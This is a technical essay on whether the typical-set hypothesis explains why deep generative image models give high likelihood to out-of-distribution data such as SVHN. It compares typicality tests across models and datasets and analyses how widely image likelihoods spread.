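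The table shows the AUROC for SVHN, first for the one-sided rule that flags low-likelihood images as out-of-distribution and then for the two-sided score. The Glow figures come from Morningstar and colleagues, who ran the typicality test on single images.

| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CelebA | Trained on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.16 → 0.69 | 0.15 → 0.78 | 0.05 → 0.93 |
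| VAE, code of 64 | 0.09 → 0.81 | 0.26 → 0.69 | 0.04 → 0.87 |
| VAE, code of 512 | 0.04 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.90 |
| Gaussian | 0.02 → 0.76 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.00 → 0.81 |
| Glow | 0.064 → 0.870 | | |

Rejecting both tails takes the detector from much worse than guessing to better than guessing for every model and every training set. A smaller PixelCNN++ that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 also improved, from 0.11 to 0.79. But the best of these results for CIFAR-10 is 0.87, and the autoregressive model's 0.69 means that the test ranks a random photograph as more atypical than a random house number in nearly a third of pairs.

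The one-sided rule fails for many kinds of model, though not all. Even the Gaussian, which captures only the average image and the correlations between pixels, gives SVHN higher density than CIFAR-10 in 98% of pairs. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the failure comes from a defect peculiar to deep generative models. However, when they trained an energy-based model, a type of network that outputs an unnormalised log-density, on CIFAR-10, the one-sided rule scored 0.529 on SVHN. That is almost the same as guessing, so the rule is still a poor detector there, but the score is far above 0.16 or 0.02.

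The two-sided AUROCs add little to the one-sided ones. Suppose the likelihoods of in-distribution photographs are spread symmetrically around their median, and every house number lies above it. Let $a$ be the one-sided AUROC, the chance that a photograph has a higher likelihood than a house number. By symmetry, a photograph is equally likely to be further below the median than the house number is above it, so the two-sided score ranks the pair wrongly with probability $2a$ and its AUROC is $1 - 2a$. This formula gives 0.68 for the autoregressive CIFAR-10 model, where the measured value is 0.69. It gives 0.872 for Glow, against a measured 0.870, and 0.90 for the TinyImageNet model, against 0.93.

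The two-sided score detects SVHN less well because it also flags low likelihoods. A detector that flagged only high likelihoods would reach 0.84 with the autoregressive CIFAR-10 model and 0.94 with Glow, but it would miss random noise. The Gaussian's two-sided score falls far below the symmetric calculation's prediction, at 0.76 instead of 0.96. Photographs almost never have higher density than house numbers under this model, so nearly all of the errors must come from photographs whose density is unusually low.

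Later work also finds that the typicality test is of limited help on single images. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) compares the test with a gradient-based method, using single images and batches of five. Both methods performed worse on single images when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32, which are more diverse than the other training sets. Bomatter and colleagues say that typicality tests and similar corrections only partly fix the failure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The two-sided score can also worsen detection on other dataset pairs, where the out-of-distribution images have lower or ordinary likelihoods.

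### How atypical the house numbers are

The average likelihood of SVHN is clearly abnormal under models of CIFAR-10. This is well established and is enough for the batch results. Premise 3 requires more, at least if it is meant to cover single images, and the evidence for single images is much weaker.

The AUROCs measure the overlap directly. A random CIFAR-10 photograph has a higher likelihood than a random house number in about 6% of pairs under Glow and 16% under the autoregressive model. House numbers are far less extreme than the coin's all-heads result, which occurred once in 38,000 runs, and their likelihoods are often within the range of the more predictable photographs. A single-image typical set wide enough to accept 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs would probably accept most house numbers too.

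This weakens the link between typicality and the missing samples. If the model's samples have roughly the same spread of likelihoods as real photographs, the model regularly generates images as likely as many house numbers, yet none of them are house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the likelihoods of samples were, if anything, more diffuse than those of training images. An unusual likelihood therefore cannot be the whole reason house numbers never appear. They must also take up only a tiny fraction of the volume of images with the same likelihood, which the typicality test does not measure.

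The two-sided score's success does not show that the learned density is accurate either. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a model mistakenly gives some foreign images too much density, their likelihoods will be further from the training average than those of in-distribution images, so a score based on that distance will beat the plain likelihood. On their account, the test compensates for a known error in the model. The AUROC would rise from 0.16 to 0.69 whether house numbers are dense but atypical under the true distribution or PixelCNN++ mistakenly gives them too much density.

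## Foreign images whose likelihoods are typical

The house numbers in SVHN prompted the typical set hypothesis, so they are the foreign images most likely to support it. A detector can rely on premise 3 only if it also holds for other foreign images. Nalisnick and colleagues ran their test on several pairs of data sets without SVHN, and in some of them the foreign images have almost exactly the same likelihoods as the in-distribution images.

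### Batches that pass the test

They trained a Glow, a PixelCNN and a VAE on FashionMNIST and tested each on MNIST digits and on NotMNIST, greyscale images of letters in many typefaces. They also trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on ImageNet, and vice versa. The table gives the share of batches that the typicality test flagged. The last column gives the false-alarm rate on test images from the dataset the model was trained on.

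| Model, training set | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 | False alarms, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% | 1% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% | 4% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
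| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The test does worst with PixelCNN on NotMNIST. At 25 images per batch, it flags 1% of the batches of letters, compared with 5% of the batches of clothing, which the model trained on. Larger batches do not help.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of likelihoods rather than just their averages, also flagged only 1% of the letter batches at M = 25, because the likelihood histograms of the letters and the clothing overlap almost perfectly. Two other tests, which used the slope of the log-density with respect to each pixel, flagged 100% and 99% of the same batches. The slope of the PixelCNN's density therefore distinguishes letters from clothing even though the density's value at each image does not. The slope-based tests were not better in general, though.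 On MNIST they caught only 59% and 70% of batches at that size, while the typicality test caught all of them.

Whether a model can distinguish ImageNet from CIFAR-10 depends on which set it was trained on. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rejects every batch of ten ImageNet images, while a Glow trained on ImageNet accepts 80% of the batches of ten CIFAR-10 images. This fits the paper's remark that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, since ImageNet is more varied. The average likelihoods differ a little, so large enough batches would make the CIFAR-10 images detectable.

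CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes not in CIFAR-10, is harder to detect. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flags only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at M = 150. Under the same rough normal model used for SVHN, this implies that the average log-likelihoods of the two datasets differ by less than a fifth of the standard deviation across single images, compared with nearly two standard deviations for SVHN.

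Nalisnick and colleagues did not find this surprising, because they regarded CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100 and their test can fail when one typical set contains the other. But the two datasets were selected separately from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Even if CIFAR-10 were a subset of CIFAR-100, that would not explain the result, because the test cannot detect foreign images when their typical set lies inside the model's, and here the foreign images are CIFAR-100.

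The last case is Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The likelihoods of CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images all peak at nearly the same value. The average likelihood of the CIFAR images is even closer to the training average than that of CelebA's own test images. Any threshold strict enough to reject the CIFAR images would therefore reject the CelebA test images first, and changing the batch size cannot fix this.

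### The same pictures under other models

PixelCNN and the VAE showed less overlap when trained on CelebA. The models also differed in how well they detected NotMNIST letters, although all three were trained on the same clothing images. The VAE detected 99% of batches of two, Glow needed batches of 25, and PixelCNN never detected the letters.

If letters lay outside the typical set because of the geometry of clothing pictures in 784 dimensions, accurate models of those pictures should roughly agree about it. They disagree, so at least one of them has the wrong density on letters, and whether foreign images are atypical depends on the model and the foreign set. Someone choosing a model for a detector would have to know which foreign images to expect, but the detector's user does not know this. Some of the disagreement could come from the individual training runs as well as from the type of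 model, because the ten repetitions behind each figure reshuffled the test images but did not retrain the models.

Even Glow's success with letters depends on the reference value. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried replacing the training average with the average over images sampled from the model, which estimates the model's entropy more directly. Glow then flagged none of the NotMNIST batches at M = 10 or M = 25, down from 69% and 100%, which they attribute to the wider spread of likelihoods among the samples. So the letters are atypical compared with real clothing but not compared with the images Glow generates. This is a further counterexample if the hypothesis concerns the model's own typical set, as they put it in their abstract.

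### Are the hard cases just near relatives?

One defence of the test is that its hardest cases are barely foreign. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same origin and format, and failing to separate a CIFAR-10 truck from a CIFAR-100 pickup truck is not a serious mistake. Wang and colleagues tested this defence by removing every CIFAR-100 class that overlaps in kind with CIFAR-10, namely vehicles and all animals except insects, leaving classes such as flowers, furniture and trees. They then scored single images the same way they had scored house numbers.

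The table shows the one-sided AUROC and then the two-sided one. The first data set named in each column is the training set.

| Model | CIFAR-10 / filtered CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CelebA / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.49 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.55 | 0.88 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.84 |
| VAE, code of 64 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.64 → 0.47 | 0.88 → 0.85 |
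| VAE, code of 512 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.19 → 0.59 | 0.76 → 0.61 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Gaussian | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.11 → 0.64 | 0.77 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.70 |

Removing related images does not fix the test. It scores between 0.55 and 0.59 at separating flowers and furniture from CIFAR-10, which is close to guessing. The models did learn something about the difference, since another score that Wang and colleagues computed with the smaller VAE reaches 0.84 on the same images.

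When a model is trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, the foreign images usually get higher likelihoods, as with SVHN, so the one-sided rule does much worse than chance. But here the shift is moderate, and most CIFAR-10 images still have likelihoods within the ordinary range for TinyImageNet. A two-sided test therefore raises the AUROC to only 0.55 with the autoregressive model.

In the CIFAR-10 / CelebA column, faces have lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, as Bishop would have expected. The two-sided score makes detection worse under every model, and with the smaller VAE, detection falls below chance.

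To narrow the differences in background and texture further, Wang and colleagues built their own data sets with BigGAN, a network that generates ImageNet-like pictures. In each set, the in-distribution pictures blended two classes, such as bus and vending machine, and the foreign pictures showed one class or the other. With the autoregressive model, the two-sided AUROC was 0.57, 0.58 and 0.57 for the three pairs of classes, and the one-sided rule did as well or better each time. These sets are weaker evidence than the natural pairs because they were designed to be difficult and a blend of two classes is an odd choice of in-distribution image.

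The defence does not apply to letters and clothing, or to the CelebA Glow, since images of trucks do not closely resemble images of celebrities. Further experiments found more pairs of this kind. Under a small PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of traffic signs score 0.59 on the two-sided test. Under a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST digits score 0.42, although the PixelCNN++ separates them from CIFAR-10 perfectly.

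### Newer models

All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and density models have improved a great deal since. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports a diffusion model that reaches 2.35 BPD on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.35 for the original Glow. With this model, the typicality test on single images has an AUROC of 0.74 on SVHN and 1.0 on both single-colour images and random pixels. The paper has no results on faces, letters or other photographs, so it doesn't show whether a better density would remove the overlaps.

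Bomatter and colleagues do include CelebA. They trained continuous normalizing flows, a current type of flow that gradually transforms noise into images, and used the single-image typicality score as a baseline. They conclude that the score still shows biases caused by the limits of the likelihood itself. Older comparisons involving CelebA also have a weakness. The original faces are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so experimenters must resize one set. Another group's detector scored 0.999 on this pair with the CIFAR-10 images enlarged and 0.502 with the faces shrunk, because enlarging blurs images and the detector can recognize them by the blur alone. Bomatter and colleagues therefore shrink the faces.

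Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used tables of data rather than photographs. They trained probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that compute exact probabilities. Each circuit learned one class, and each of the other classes in turn served as foreign. Averaged over five data sets, the typicality test detected 35% of foreign batches of 10, 61% of batches of 100 and 85% of batches of 1,000.

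At 100 observations per batch, the detection rate averaged 0.61 across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A rate between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.49, so the test must have caught nearly all batches for some pairs and nearly none for others. The foreign classes were not inherently hard to detect, since two other tests caught every batch of 200 or more observations. The 85% at the largest batch size overstates the typicality test's performance, because the test also flagged 75% of batches of real in-distribution data at that size. Bhumika K and colleagues had set the thresholds using samples from the circuits, and with batches that large the test picked up the circuits' own errors. On MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, the test did much better, detecting 94% of batches of ten.

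### Why some foreign sets must pass

A batch test compares averages, so one can work out which distributions escape it. As a batch from a foreign distribution $q$ grows, its average negative log-likelihood under the model $p$ settles at

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = H[q] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The test cannot detect a foreign distribution $q$ if the expected negative log-likelihood of its samples under the model $p$ equals the model's entropy $H[p]$. This happens when the entropy of $q$ is lower than $H[p]$ by exactly the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which can be very large.

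If the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a foreign Gaussian whose independent components have mean $\sqrt{0.5}$ (about 0.71) and variance 0.5 has the same average log-likelihood as the model's own samples, because the average squared value of a component is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as it is under the model. The foreign distribution's entropy is 0.5 bits per dimension lower than the model's, and its divergence from the model is 0.5 bits per dimension, or 1,536 bits per image. The foreign images are brighter and less noisy, and anyone could tell them from the model's samples at a glance, but the typicality test could not do so even with a batch of a million.

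Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result in their Proposition 1, which covers any detection score computed from a single image, even one that uses perfect knowledge of the in-distribution. If different images can share the same score, there are foreign distributions that the score cannot detect at all, because at every threshold it flags foreign images exactly as often as in-distribution ones.

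The proof builds such a distribution by keeping the distribution of scores and changing which images appear at each score. For a simple version, suppose someone tosses the biased coin 100 times and then rearranges the results so that all the tails come first. The rearranged sequence has the same number of tails as the original, so it has the same probability under the coin. Any score based on that probability is therefore the same for both sequences, although a person would notice the sorting immediately.

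Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a standard Gaussian $P$ in two dimensions. They make two foreign distributions by moving samples without changing their distance from the centre, which keeps their density under $P$ the same.

- For $Q$, they flip the sign of $x_2$ whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The sample (1.2, −0.5) becomes (1.2, 0.5). All of $Q$ falls in two of the four quadrants.
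- For $R$, they move each sample to a point $(z, z)$ with $z^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$. The same sample becomes about (0.92, 0.92). All of $R$ falls on the diagonal.

All three points have a log-density of −2.68, and the log-densities of $P$, $Q$ and $R$ have identical distributions. A score based on the density therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 against both $Q$ and $R$. But checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign gives an AUROC of 0.75 against $Q$, and checking whether they are equal separates $R$ from $P$ perfectly.

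The proposition applies equally to every rival score, so it is not a special objection to typicality. It does mean that defending any detector requires saying which foreign distributions matter. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a similar conclusion about learning a detector from in-distribution samples. They prove that no algorithm can succeed in general, even with unlimited samples and even if no input could come from both distributions. Detection becomes learnable under further assumptions, for example that some fixed distance separates the two kinds of input. Letters and celebrity faces are standard data sets that researchers did not design to defeat likelihood-based detectors, which is a reason not to dismiss $Q$ and $R$ as contrivances that never arise in practice.

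### When likelihood is no better than chance

Zhang and colleagues also say that the typicality score is no better than chance whenever the log-likelihood is no better than chance, because the score subtracts a constant from the log-likelihood, which only shifts and rescales its distribution. But the score also takes an absolute value, so log-likelihoods equally far above and below the training average get the same score. This can separate two distributions that a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood cannot.

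The remark is right if the two distributions of likelihoods coincide, as they do for $P$, $Q$ and $R$ and very nearly do for PixelCNN on letters. It is wrong if one is shifted. Suppose both are normal with the same spread, and the foreign one has a different average. If the one-sided AUROC is $a$, the two-sided AUROC is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

To see why, let $X$ be an in-distribution image's log-likelihood minus the in-distribution average, and let $Y$ be the same difference for a foreign image. The score ranks the pair correctly if $Y^2 > X^2$, which means that $Y - X$ and $Y + X$ have the same sign. If $X$ and $Y$ have equal spreads, $Y - X$ and $Y + X$ are independent, and each is negative with probability $a$.

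The formula gives 0.5 for $a = 0.5$, as the remark requires. For the autoregressive result on SVHN ($a = 0.16$), it gives 0.73, and the measured value was 0.69. For TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10, it gives 0.60, and the measured value was 0.55. For CIFAR-10 / CelebA ($a = 0.88$), it gives 0.79, and the measured value was 0.77. Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why the test works on SVHN relies on the same effect.

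The remark can also fail when the foreign and in-distribution likelihoods have the same average. If the foreign likelihoods have twice the standard deviation of the in-distribution ones, the one-sided rule scores exactly 0.5 and the two-sided rule scores 0.70. If they have half the standard deviation, the two-sided rule scores 0.30, because the foreign likelihoods cluster more tightly around the typical value than the in-distribution ones do.

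Something similar happened with a VAE that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on FashionMNIST. The one-sided AUROC was 0.45. The two-sided AUROC was 0.36, meaning that in 64% of pairs of one image from each dataset, the CIFAR-10 image had the more atypical likelihood.

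## Whether image likelihoods concentrate

Premise 1 is that the likelihoods of in-distribution images concentrate, so that nearly all of them lie close to one value. This is true of samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, but high dimension alone doesn't guarantee it. Mixing two Gaussians can prevent this concentration.

### A mixture of two Gaussians

Suppose we draw each sample in 3,072 dimensions, with equal probability, from either a standard Gaussian or a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1/2 in every direction. The samples then lie in two thin shells, one near radius 55.4 and the other near 27.7.

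Halving the standard deviation doubles the typical density once for every dimension. The samples in the inner shell therefore have a log-density about $3072 \ln 2 \approx 2{,}129$ nats higher than those in the outer shell, or exactly 1 BPD. Within each shell the log-densities vary by only about 39 nats, as they do for a single Gaussian. The entropy is the average over both groups:

$$H = \frac{D}{2}\ln(2\pi e) - \frac{D}{2}\ln 2 + \ln 2$$

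This value lies midway between the groups, about 1,065 nats or 27 of their standard deviations from each, so almost no sample has a log-density near the average. A typical set with a margin of 0.1 BPD has practically zero probability, while one with a margin of 0.6 BPD contains practically every sample, along with every point whose log-density falls between the groups.

Points in between, at radius 36, have a negative log-density equal to the entropy, although the mixture practically never produces a point there. An out-of-distribution Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.65 puts all its samples near that radius. If each sample were scored individually by how far its negative log-density is from the entropy, nearly all of these samples would look more typical than the mixture's own, so the AUROC would be close to 0.

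The average log-density over a batch still converges. The log-density of one sample has a standard deviation of about 0.5 BPD, so the average of 100 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.05 BPD and falls within 0.1 BPD of the entropy about 95% of the time.

### How a network can measure a density

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, tested whether photographs behave like one Gaussian or more like the mixture. They used a network that takes an image with Gaussian noise added, along with the variance of the noise, and directly outputs an estimate of the image's negative log-density under the distribution of noisy images at that noise level.

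Training matches two derivatives of this output. The derivative with respect to the image indicates how to remove the noise, so the network learns it by denoising, as a diffusion model does. Guth and colleagues showed that denoising alone is not enough, using an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 4 in 1,000 dimensions. The network learned the slope of the density near each Gaussian's shell of samples, but it could not learn the density of one shell relative to the other because there was almost no data between them. Its estimate of that ratio depended on the random starting weights.

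The derivative with respect to the noise variance makes it possible to compare the heights of the two groups. Adding noise eventually merges them, so the change in density can be tracked from one group up through the noise levels and back down to the other. At the highest level, the images are almost pure Gaussian noise, whose entropy has a known formula. This fixes the last unknown constant, and the network recovered the true density of the test mixture.

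### How widely photographs vary

In their main measurement, Guth and colleagues computed the log-density of all 50,000 ImageNet test images, in greyscale at 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 dimensions. The highest and lowest values differed by 34.4 decibels per dimension. Ten decibels per dimension is a factor of ten for every pixel, so the ratio of the highest density to the lowest is about $10^{14{,}000}$, a difference of 32,400 nats in log-density. The log-densities of 50,000 samples from a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions would span a little under 400 nats.

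The shape of the distribution gives a better measure of spread than the extremes of a large sample. The log-densities have a long tail on the high side and a short one on the low side, and a Gumbel distribution fits them well. The fitted parameters give a standard deviation of about 4.1 decibels per dimension, which is 1.35 BPD or 3,800 nats.

The table compares this with the other cases. The CIFAR-10 value is the rough guess that reproduced the typicality test's results on batches of two house-number images, not a direct measurement.

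| Distribution | Dimensions | Standard deviation, nats | Standard deviation, BPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 3,072 | 39 | 0.02 |
| Upper limit for any log-concave density | 3,072 | 55 | 0.03 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 3,072 | 1,065 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 under Glow, rough guess | 3,072 | 1,170 | 0.55 |
| Greyscale ImageNet, Guth and colleagues | 4,096 | 3,800 | 1.35 |

The likelihoods of photographs vary far more than the Gaussian analogy allows, and the CIFAR-10 guess puts their spread close to that of the two-shell mixture. The ImageNet figure is about 60 times the limit for a log-concave density in 4,096 dimensions, so Bobkov and Madiman's theorem does not apply. Guth and colleagues also tested the shape of the density by blending pairs of photographs. The blend usually had a much lower density than either photograph, but blends of densely textured pictures had a slightly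 higher density.

Stored pixels have 256 levels, so if the density were constant between neighbouring levels, a density above 24.1 decibels per dimension would give a stored image a probability above one. According to the Gumbel fit, about 1% of the images lie above that point, so their scores can't be read as probabilities of stored images. The scores of the other 99% still spread over several bits per dimension.

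Models trained in the same way on CelebA and CIFAR-10 gave similarly skewed distributions, though the Gumbel curve fitted them less closely. Some of the lowest scores on CelebA came from corrupted files, and the unusually high ones on CIFAR-10 came from greyscale images.

### Which images lie at each end

The most probable ImageNet images show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while the least probable are full of dense texture. Changing an image's brightness hardly affects its probability density, but raising its contrast lowers that density.

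*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two of the earlier paper's three authors, extended the method to noise that differs between pixels or between spatial frequencies. It again recovered the Gumbel distribution, and smoother images again tended to score higher. Zilberstein and colleagues used the density, among other things, to compare methods that fill in missing parts of images. Compared with the original image, one common method's fillings were too probable and another's were too improbable.

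*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) describes the most and least probable images differently. Its ImageNet model reached a better average likelihood than the 2025 one, and it gave higher density to sharper images than to blurrier ones. The two descriptions aren't strictly incompatible, because a crisp object on a white background is both sharp and mostly smooth. But the difference suggests caution about using a single model to judge which images are probable. The 2026 results don't contradict the size of the spread.

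### Whether the spread is real

An error in the overall constant would shift every image's score equally and leave the spread unchanged. Errors that vary from image to image are a greater concern. Guth and colleagues tested for some of these by training two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images and comparing their scores for the same images. The scores differed by roughly 0.1 decibels per dimension, about one fortieth of the standard deviation across images. With much smaller training sets, the two networks' scores differed widely.

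Agreement between the networks rules out accidents of the training sample, but not a bias that both share. The evidence against a large bias is indirect. On colour ImageNet the method scored 3.36 BPD, comparable to strong models of other kinds, although differences in image preparation and scoring can shift such figures by half a bit. The authors also warn that nothing controls the learned density away from the training distribution, so the method may be unreliable for detecting out-of-distribution images. That matters less for premise 1, which concerns only in-distribution images.

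### Why both ends turn up in one data set

A set of 50,000 images can contain two kinds of picture whose densities differ by a factor of $10^{14{,}000}$. Because probability is density times volume, the denser kind must occupy a region smaller by nearly the same factor. In a single Gaussian, as the radius increases, volume grows faster than density falls until the shell, and more slowly beyond it, so almost all the probability lies near one radius. For photographs, the changes in density and volume nearly cancel over a huge range of densities, so the probability spreads across the whole range.

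Guth and colleagues found signs of this around individual images. They estimated the number of directions in which a picture can change slightly and stay probable. This number was small for high-density pictures and nearly 4,096 for low-density ones.

Their argument about mixtures also shows how little density reveals about frequency. If a class of images has frequency $f$ and fills a region of characteristic size $r$ in each of $D$ dimensions, its negative log-density is about

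$$D \ln r - \ln f$$

In the two-shell mixture, cutting the inner group's share from 50% to 1% would lower its log-density by only 3.9 nats, a small part of its 2,129-nat advantage. So a type of image can be rare and still have by far the highest density.

The groups do not have to be discrete either. Guth and colleagues mention a simple distribution that produces the Gumbel shape, in which the direction in image space is chosen at random and the distance $r$ from the centre follows an exponential distribution. In many dimensions, the log-density is roughly $-D \ln r$ plus a constant. The distance is like the contrast of the picture. Doubling it lowers the log-density by about 1 BPD, and because every pixel shares the same contrast, the changes add up instead of cancelling. The standard deviation is about 1.85 BPD however many pixels the picture has, so larger images would not concentrate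 any better. The law of large numbers fails across pixels for the same reason it fails when all the tosses in a sequence depend on one hidden choice of coin.

*Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) uses the spread of likelihoods under a density model of greyscale ImageNet to evaluate synthetic images. Noise-like sources had lower likelihoods than real images, while some other sources had likelihoods in too narrow a range. A two-sided test on single images would tend to classify images from these narrow-range sources as typical.

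### Whether training images are typical of the model

So far the images have been real, but the original conjecture is about the model's typical set. The letters passed the typicality test when its reference value came from model samples, and that result is part of a wider comparison. The table gives the share of batches flagged with each reference value.

| Glow trained on | Batches from | M | Reference from training images | Reference from model samples |
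|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 10 | 69% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 25 | 1% | 6% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 2 | 78% | 29% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 16% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

Training images gave equal or better detection than samples in every setting except one, MNIST digits in batches of two under the clothing model. The advantage ranges from total to negligible. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute it mostly to the wider scatter of the samples' likelihoods, which should matter less as batches grow. That fits the results for house numbers under the ImageNet model, but it fits the letters less well, since the test caught none of them at either batch size. A shift in the average likelihood would explain the letters better. At M = 25 the test flagged 6%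 of real clothing and none of the letters, though the 6% has a standard deviation of five points over the repetitions.

With many images, the gap between the two reference values approaches

$$H[p^*] + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) - H[p]$$

A gap shows that the model is imperfect, but an imperfect model can also have no gap if its errors cancel. If there is a gap, a large enough batch of training images falls outside the model's typical set.

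A small model error can put real images outside the model's typical set, and the more strongly likelihoods concentrate, the smaller the error needed. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.1. The model's average score on the data is only 0.012 BPD worse than a perfect model's, a difference few people would notice in a table of results. But the data lie near radius 55.4, while the model's samples lie near radius 61. The average data point has a log-density 267 nats above that of the model's samples, which is nearly seven standard deviations of the samples' log-density, so practically every data point is atypical of the model.

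Real image models avoid this problem for single images because their likelihoods vary so much. A gap of 0.125 BPD, the size in this example, is small beside a standard deviation of 0.55, but it would show up in batches of more than about 130 images. The probabilistic circuits that flagged 75% of real batches of 1,000 had the same problem because their thresholds came from the circuits' own samples. Setting the thresholds from training images avoids most of it.

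### One image and a batch

Premise 1, in the form the Gaussian suggests, fails for a single image. The house numbers' advantage of 1.075 BPD is about 2,290 nats. If the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs were as concentrated as a Gaussian's, that would be 58 standard deviations, and a single house number would be unmistakable. But the standard deviation is roughly 0.55 BPD, which makes the advantage only about two standard deviations, so premise 2 has to rest on other evidence, such as the missing samples.

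The average log-likelihood of a batch of images still concentrates, since this requires no assumption about pixels. A batch must contain about 900 CIFAR-10 photographs for its average to be as stable as the log-density of one Gaussian sample, but far smaller batches are enough to detect images of house numbers.

However, a batch can fail even if it contains no out-of-distribution images. In the two-shell mixture, 100 samples that all come from the inner shell would fail any sensible batch test, although each is an ordinary sample. A hundred ImageNet photographs of small objects on white backgrounds would probably fail too. The test detects only that the batch is not a random draw from the training distribution.

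## Why simple images get high density

According to Premise 2, the high density of the house numbers shows that they lie in a region with almost no probability. The likelihood of a single house-number image is weak evidence for this, because the likelihoods of photographs vary so widely. The house numbers may also have high density because they are simple images, which take few bits to describe. This simpler explanation does not depend on the typical set.

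### Divergence plus entropy

The average negative log-likelihood of a foreign set is its own entropy plus its divergence from the model, and this identity has already shown how some foreign sets pass the typicality test. It comes from splitting the negative log-likelihood of an image into two parts, where $q$ is the foreign distribution and $p$ the model:

$$-\log p(x) = -\log q(x) + \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

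Averaging over images from $q$ turns the first part into the entropy $H[q]$ and the second into the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

In data compression, the sum of entropy and divergence is an average code length. The quantity $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the number of bits that an ideal code built for $p$ uses for $x$. A code built for photographs of frogs and trucks uses extra bits on house numbers, and the divergence is the average number of extra bits. But if house numbers need few bits even with a code built for them, the total can still be lower than for a photograph of a frog or truck.

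Suppose the model is perfect, so that in-distribution images average exactly $H[p]$. The foreign average then differs from theirs by

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \big(H[p] - H[q]\big)$$

and there are three cases:

- If the divergence is smaller than the entropy gap $H[p]-H[q]$, the foreign images have higher likelihoods than typical.
- If the two are equal, the foreign images have typical likelihoods on average.
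- If the divergence is larger, the foreign images have lower likelihoods, and Bishop's threshold points the right way.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses entropy to explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN. A model's average log-likelihood on a data set equals minus the sum of the data's entropy and the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. Training can ignore the entropy because it is the same for every model, but it differs between data sets. CIFAR-10 seems far more complex than SVHN, and FashionMNIST than MNIST, so even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could give higher likelihoods to SVHN, and a perfect model of FashionMNIST could do the same for MNIST.

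The identity also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If the foreign images have more entropy than the training images, the entropy gap is negative, and since the divergence is never negative, a perfect model must give the foreign images lower likelihoods on average than the training images. So of two perfect models, one for each data set, at most one can give the other's images a higher average likelihood than its own.

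### The house numbers, worked through

Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN an average of 2.389 BPD, which is the sum of SVHN's entropy and its divergence from the model. The entropy is unknown, but no model's average BPD on SVHN can be lower. Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 BPD, so the entropy is at most 2.057 BPD and the divergence at least 0.332, or about 1,020 bits per image. For MNIST under the FashionMNIST model, the same subtraction gives a divergence of at least 0.571 BPD, or about 448 bits per image.

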